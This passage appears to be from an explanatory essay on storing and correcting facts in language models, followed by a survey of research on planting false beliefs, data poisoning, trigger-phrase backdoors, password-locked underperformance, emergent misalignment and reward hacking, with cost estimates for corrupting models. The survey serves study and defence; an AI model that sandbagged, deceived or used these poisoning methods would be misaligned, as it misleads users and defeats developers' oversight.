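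The table gives the percentage of questions that models with 360 million parameters answered correctly after training on 90 billion tokens of web text. The PopQA results cover only its questions about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.3 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Standard, with documents | 15.3 | 33.9 | 42.5 |
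| Co-LMLM | 21.7 | 50.6 | 36.9 |
| Co-LMLM, with documents | 27.8 | 51.8 | 48.8 |
| Co-LMLM, without its store | 0.5 | 17.3 | 9.2 |

The 21.7% is close to the 23.5% that the 8-billion-parameter WikiExpert scored on the original SimpleQA after Active Reading on all of Wikipedia. The two sets of questions overlap but aren't identical. Training Co-LMLM took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of WikiExpert's total, but this excludes the computation used to mark the facts in the training text.

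Co-LMLM did badly without its store, which Feldman and colleagues take as evidence that the knowledge had moved out of the parameters. However, the standard model scored almost as badly on SimpleQA Verified and PopQA, so it had little knowledge for the store to replace on those tests. A test of completing factual sentences gives clearer evidence, because the standard model scored 50.5% and Co-LMLM without its store scored 33.3%. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a much harder test of the method, because it could learn many more facts from mentions the marking process missed.

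Correcting a fact in this kind of store may also take more than one change. The software makes a separate entry for every marked mention of a fact, so "Copperton" might appear as Andoria's capital in dozens of entries. A developer would have to correct them all, or the model could still retrieve the old capital.

### When the store returns the wrong entry

When a model searches for facts instead of remembering them, searching becomes the main source of error. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model searched at the right point but retrieved nothing that contained the answer. In 12 it failed to search for the right thing, and in only one did it retrieve the answer and then misuse it. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved material about a cinematographer and a photography magazine. Some errors came from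 the questions, such as one that asked who wrote *Rage*, a title that at least five books share.

Forcing the model to search before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers on the 1,399 PopQA questions but made 63 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 38.

Lu, Wei and colleagues warn that wrong retrievals become more likely as a store grows, because more entries could match each question. Suppose each unrelated entry independently has a 1 in 10 million chance of matching a question better than the right entry does. The chance that at least one does is 0.002% with 200 unrelated entries and 86% with 20 million.

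Real stores seem to do much better than that. When Feldman and colleagues increased their store from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries, the model became only slightly worse at predicting text from Simple English Wikipedia, and much better at predicting web text whose facts the smaller store often lacked. Most new entries are irrelevant to a given question, so the number of similar entries, such as people with the same name, probably matters more than the total. But this test measured how well the model predicted whole passages, which is less direct than measuring the share of questions it answers correctly.

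The store can also contain errors. In a check of 790 facts that the marking software identified, about a quarter had a fault, such as a marked passage that was too short or a question that didn't match the answer.

### The case for keeping facts in the parameters

Recalling a fact from a model's parameters avoids the delay of a search. In Lu, Wei and colleagues' tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, document retrieval increased the time before the first token from 32 to 135 milliseconds and cut the writing speed from 53 to 25 tokens a second. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for one question to a chatbot, but it can add up for a system that needs hundreds of facts to finish a task. Lookups can be faster than this. Co-LMLM takes about 2 milliseconds to form each query, not counting the search itself.

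Another argument for storing facts in a model's parameters is that the model can connect facts that no single document brings together. If one document names Tinbury as the capital and another describes Tinbury's famous animal, a keyword search for "the capital's famous animal" may find only the first. The system can search again using what it found, but this takes more time. If both facts are in the parameters, the model can in principle combine them without searching.

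A model with two facts in its parameters often still fails to answer a question that needs both, as Llama 3 did with the invented capitals. Retrieval is not clearly worse on such questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, retrieval raised Mistral's score from 21.0 to 29.8, while further training on Wikipedia lowered it to 16.0. Retrieval changed Llama 3.1's score by less than one point.

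The argument is stronger for knowledge that comes from many documents, such as which contract clauses are unusual, because no single entry contains it. A model also needs some knowledge to detect when it should search and when a result is about the wrong subject. So it makes sense to leave general knowledge in the parameters even if the store holds most of the birthdays.

### Choosing for 200 corrections and for 20 million

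For 200 corrections, the easiest option may be to put them all in the prompt. At 25 tokens each, they add about 5,000 tokens, which current models can easily process before every question. A store of question-and-answer entries avoids that extra processing, and the developer can test several wordings of all 200 questions by hand.

If the model has to work without a store or a long prompt, 200 facts are also few enough to put in the parameters with MEMIT, which was built for thousands. Fine-tuning should work too, if the developer states each fact in varied ways and in both directions, mixes in many facts the model already knows, and uses self-distillation. In a training set of 16,000 facts, the 200 corrections would make up 1.25%, and the formula from PaLM 2-S predicts a loss of only 0.1 points from learning them. The developer should still check questions about similarly named subjects,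 where the damage is likely to be greatest.

Direct editing looks like the worst choice for 20 million corrections. *UltraEdit* claims to support up to 2 million, a tenth of that number. At 13.3 bits each, the corrected facts would also take up 45% of the estimated capacity of five feed-forward matrices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and those matrices already hold other information.

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 million facts is affordable for a large company. The facts would need under 2% of the model's estimated capacity. With 1,000 exposures of 25 tokens each and an equal amount of general text, training would take about 5 × 10²² operations, an eighth of the number used to train WikiExpert. But WikiExpert still failed to answer most SimpleQA questions correctly and became worse at mathematics and programming, and nobody has shown that self-distillation prevents forgetting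 when a model is trained on millions of new facts. If the facts keep changing, the developer also has to repeat the training.

A store is therefore the best choice for 20 million corrections. It would be less than a tenth of the size of Co-LMLM's smaller store. Its compressed search keys would take up about 5 gigabytes, assuming about 240 bytes each as in that store, and the text would take up more. The hard part for the developer is making sure that users' questions reach the right entries, because nobody can check 20 million by hand.

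The developer can start by carefully testing the corrections that people ask about most. If questions follow the 1/rank pattern, the top 2,000 corrections account for about 47% of questions about the whole set. For the rest, the developer can test a random sample and have the model abstain when the closest entry is a poor match. The model may then decline some questions whose answers are in the store, but it is less likely to give an answer about the wrong mayor.

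## Planting false facts, and training a general tendency to answer falsely

An attacker can corrupt a model with the same methods a developer uses to correct it, and the limit in step 4 of the argument applies to both. But the limit doesn't help a user who asks about a falsified entry, and it doesn't apply to training that makes a model answer wrongly in general.

### Making a model believe a false claim

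AI safety researchers do much of the research on planting false claims. They want to know, for example, how a model behaves when it falsely believes that nobody is testing it. Their usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them.

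Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models come to believe such claims, where "believing" a claim mostly means behaving as if it were true. They planted 24 false claims in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, normally one in each copy. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested three aspects of belief:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim where it matters only indirectly. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
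- *Robustness* is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
- *Internal representation* is whether the model's internal states for the claim resemble those for true statements. The researchers checked this with simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones.

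Fine-tuning on documents did well on all three, but the results depended on how plausible the claim was. Models defended plausible falsehoods in debate, often citing details from the training documents. They were less consistent about claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text about it. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference in the one reasoning model tested this way. The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation on most tests.

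The other methods did worse. A model that received the claim in its prompt used it readily in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed even the tests of generality. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it changes one association at a time, so the researchers had to cut each claim's several paragraphs of background into single sentences.

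The classifiers labelled most of the planted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true claims into one smaller model and trained stricter classifiers to find any consistent difference between true and false statements. These detected most of the false claims but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training ended, and three of the five dated shortly before that.

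### When false statements compete with true ones

The documents in that study all supported the false claim, whereas false statements on the web compete with true ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained small Qwen models on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the fastest animal and the atomic number of gold, and varied the share of statements that were false.

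When a tenth of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to 55–64% when all or nearly all were. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half to all, which overstates the result at half. The share of uncertain answers changed much less, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the false one.

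These results suggest that a false claim has to outnumber the true statements about the same fact. That is difficult for the capital of France but might take only a few documents for an obscure mayor's birthday. However, Churina and colleagues found that common knowledge, such as the cheetah being the fastest animal, was easier to overturn than more specialised facts. All of their facts were fairly well known, so the experiment provides little evidence about obscure ones.

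The number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the training text when nothing in that text contradicts them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to react to a hidden trigger phrase, and found that this required a nearly constant number of planted documents regardless of how much clean text the model also trained on. No true statements contradict a made-up trigger, so the result may not apply to well-known facts.

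Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, and the model became more likely to make harmful medical errors. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Checking the models' output against a database of medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

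### How many claims, and at what cost

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, planted false capitals in eight models with statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They seem to have used 11 countries, since the paper counts 33 pairs of country and training run in a part of the work that apparently had three runs. They also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires.

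The table shows how few claims these studies planted in any one model. It leaves out the classifier test with 20 false claims, which didn't measure cost.

| Study | False claims in one model | Training text for each claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 1 | About 20 million tokens | Plausible claims mostly survived challenges |
| Churina and colleagues | 52 | Up to about 240,000 tokens | Models preferred 55–64% of the false answers when nearly all statements were false |
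| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | About 11 | 1,000 statements | Models preferred 96–100% of the false capitals |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1 story | 100 passages | The model repeated the story in 15 of 36 answers |

The studies used very different amounts of text because they had different standards of success. The 20 million tokens are also more than the minimum. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically began to appear after 1 to 5 million tokens, though implausible claims needed more. Even a million tokens is 40 times the 25,000 that 1,000 exposures to a simple fact would take. A planted claim needs more text because it has to displace something the model has already learned and hold up in many kinds of conversation.

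None of these studies increased the number of claims to see how much more training was needed. If each claim needs its own documents, the amount of training should rise at least in proportion to the number of claims. It could rise faster if the claims interfere with one another, as new facts interfered with old ones in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

These rough estimates assume that compute grows in proportion to the number of claims. Slocum and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, so planting one claim took about 40 million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a twenty-thousandth of what WikiExpert took. Planting one false claim for every article in English Wikipedia would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. Falsifying every statement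 in Wikidata would take nearly 3 × 10²⁸, more than 50 times that estimate. Using only as much text per claim as Churina and colleagues did would reduce the Wikidata figure to about 1.7 × 10²⁶, but many of the claims would probably fail.

The cost of training therefore limits anyone who wants to falsify an encyclopaedia entry by entry. An outsider with a small budget could plant some false claims but not millions. The few organisations that could pay for that much training already build the largest models and have little need to corrupt one this way.

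### An attacker may need only one entry

The limit on volume protects the encyclopaedia as a whole, but not a single entry that an attacker targets. A developer who wants an accurate encyclopaedia has to get millions of entries right, whereas an attacker may care about only one, such as the safety of a particular drug or the reputation of one politician.

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can plant a false claim in it with little computation, so I don't think the training cost offers much protection. Access is a bigger obstacle. An outsider can't fine-tune a company's private copy of its model, and has to get false text into the training data instead. But anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result.

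A single false entry is also hard to find. A random sample of 10,000 Wikidata statements has about a 1 in 165,000 chance of including a particular one. Developers can look for other signs. Slocum and colleagues found that simple versions of their method made models bring up the planted subject in unrelated conversations, and that models often revealed the claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. But better training reduced the unrelated mentions, and the models probably revealed the claims because the training documents described them as surprising.

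### Does a false claim clash with the facts around it?

A model might reject a planted falsehood, or at least not act on it, because the falsehood conflicts with other facts the model has learned. For example, the claim that Berlin is the capital of France conflicts with what the model has learned about the French parliament, the Eiffel Tower and Germany, and an attacker who changes only one entry leaves all of that unchanged.

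Tian and Rizoiu tested part of this with a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital almost every time. In the game, however, the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after training on false statements than after matched training on true ones.

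This supports the reply, but the game also makes it hard for the false capital to win. The true and false capitals call for different answers to four of the seven questions, and the false one normally wins only if at least three of those four answers match it. The training statements were also simple sentences, and Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments with Andoria had shown that a model can learn such sentences without being able to use the facts in them. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, claims planted with varied documents did carry over to related tasks. The weak effect in the game may therefore come from the training text rather than from conflict with other facts.

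The conflict can also do harm without making the model reject the claim. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of games that ended with the true capital fell from 88% to 62%, while the share that ended with the false capital rose by only 10 percentage points. The remaining games ended with other cities, because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and Berlin can point to Madrid. Some facts that passed the direct test also led to wrong choices in the game. Further training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but not the decisions that depended on them.

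The bushfire experiment is closer to real misinformation. After training on the false posts, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of those 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The model often repeated the story without the number 183, and misleading wording produced the claim even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. A check for the false number alone would have missed many of these claims. The sample is small, though, and the number of answers making the claim ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across the three training runs.

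The reply therefore works best for absurd claims, which conflict with much of what the model knows. It is weak for a plausible falsehood about a drug or a politician, which an attacker would be more likely to choose.

### Training a tendency instead of a list

If an attacker wants a model to give a particular false value for every fact, the model has to store all those values. By the counting bound, this takes as much capacity as storing true ones. Making the model give any wrong answer takes much less. If a fact has 10,000 possible values, 9,999 are wrong, and a model that has stored the right one can avoid it every time by following a single rule, which also applies to facts that appear nowhere in the new training text.

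Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, built a model that behaves roughly like this in one field. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model's answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the model failed on new problems that it could solve when the password was present. It often correctly labelled its own wrong solutions as false when the researchers showed them to it, so the training had probably changed its answers more than its knowledge.

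A short quiz on capitals would reveal a tendency like this if it were always present. But the password shows that it may be present only under certain conditions, and a test run without those conditions can miss it.

There is also evidence that training a model on bad answers in one field can make it give bad answers in others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a similar effect after training on wrong advice in single fields such as health or car maintenance.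 Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

Both papers mainly measure harmful answers, and a model can give harmful advice while still getting nearly every capital and birth date right. So they show that a tendency can spread with little training, but not that it would make a model answer encyclopaedia questions falsely.

False facts alone don't seem to spread this way. Tian and Rizoiu trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on false capitals, then gave it the MMLU test, which has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects. It scored 4.4 points below the original model, but a model trained in the same way on true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference between the two was not distinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a false claim about the spleen. Churina and colleagues found that their false facts damaged commonsense reasoning, but the models'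 results on tests of values and behaviour changed little.

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of training text teach different things. A document that calls Berlin the capital of France gives the model a wrong fact but doesn't show an assistant misleading a user, as the insecure code examples did. The effect disappeared when those examples included an innocent reason for the insecure code.

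Planting a belief may also be a poor way to control a tendency. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its work. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave more widely. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the flaws. The documents totalled about 200 million tokens, ten times what Slocum and colleagues used for one claim, but training on them did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

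### A model that accepts any claim in its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used false facts to train a general tendency to treat any claim in a marked part of the prompt as the model's own knowledge. They wanted to spare researchers from training a new model for every set of false beliefs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed, and then tested the model with facts it had never seen.

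On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 points. The model also improved on facts outside the training set.

The general method can take far fewer documents than planting false facts one at a time. Sutradhar and Roger used 200 to 500 documents for each training fact, so 10,000 facts took between 2 and 5 million documents. Their comparison models, each trained on a single false fact, took 10,000 documents each. The general method therefore uses fewer documents once researchers need more than about 500 false facts, and additional facts need no further training.

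The resulting beliefs are shallower than those from separate training. The model was more likely to give up a claim when a user challenged it, and it did worse on events dated after its original training. The 86% score was measured on new facts written by the same generator as the training facts, and results on two public collections were lower. Another round of training taught the model not to mention the prompt as its source, but that round rewarded the same behaviour that the main test measures, so the later scores are harder to trust.

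The method also doesn't falsify an encyclopaedia by itself, because somebody still has to put each false claim in the prompt when a user asks about it, much as a developer supplies corrections through retrieval. The model has learned to accept claims in its prompt, but the false claims themselves aren't stored in its parameters.

### Honesty training

Developers can also train a general tendency to answer honestly. Wang and colleagues tested ways to make models more honest in five settings where the models often said things they had evidence were false. In one setting, Claude gave wrong answers to questions from users who seemed to intend harm. The best method trained models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, using examples unrelated to the five settings. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also asked for honesty.

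The researchers chose settings that produced lies, so the 27% doesn't show how honest models normally are. In the setting with harmful users, the starting rate was zero by design. But the improvement shows that training on some honest answers can make a model more honest on subjects the training never covered.

Like abstention, however, honesty training adds no facts to the model. It also offers little protection against a planted belief, because an honest model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F will say so. An attacker can therefore train a model to answer falsely about everything it knows, while a defender who trains it to be honest can't make it answer correctly about more than it knows. A larger training budget for the defender doesn't remove this advantage.

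### Restoring knowledge that developers have filtered out

The bottleneck helps the defender when an attacker wants to add a large body of true knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. If a model has the answers in its parameters but has learned to refuse questions, a little fine-tuning can bring them out, whereas a model that never stored the answers has to learn them one by one.

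In tests, the filtered models substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. The filtered models' unrelated abilities did not suffer. By the usual rule, though, that much training takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly less than planting one false claim in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The result is therefore good evidence of protection against someone with a small budget, but little evidence of protection against a well-funded group.

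Retrieval can give a model information without training. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search. A company that runs its own model can restrict what the model searches for and reads, but people who download a model can give it any documents they have.
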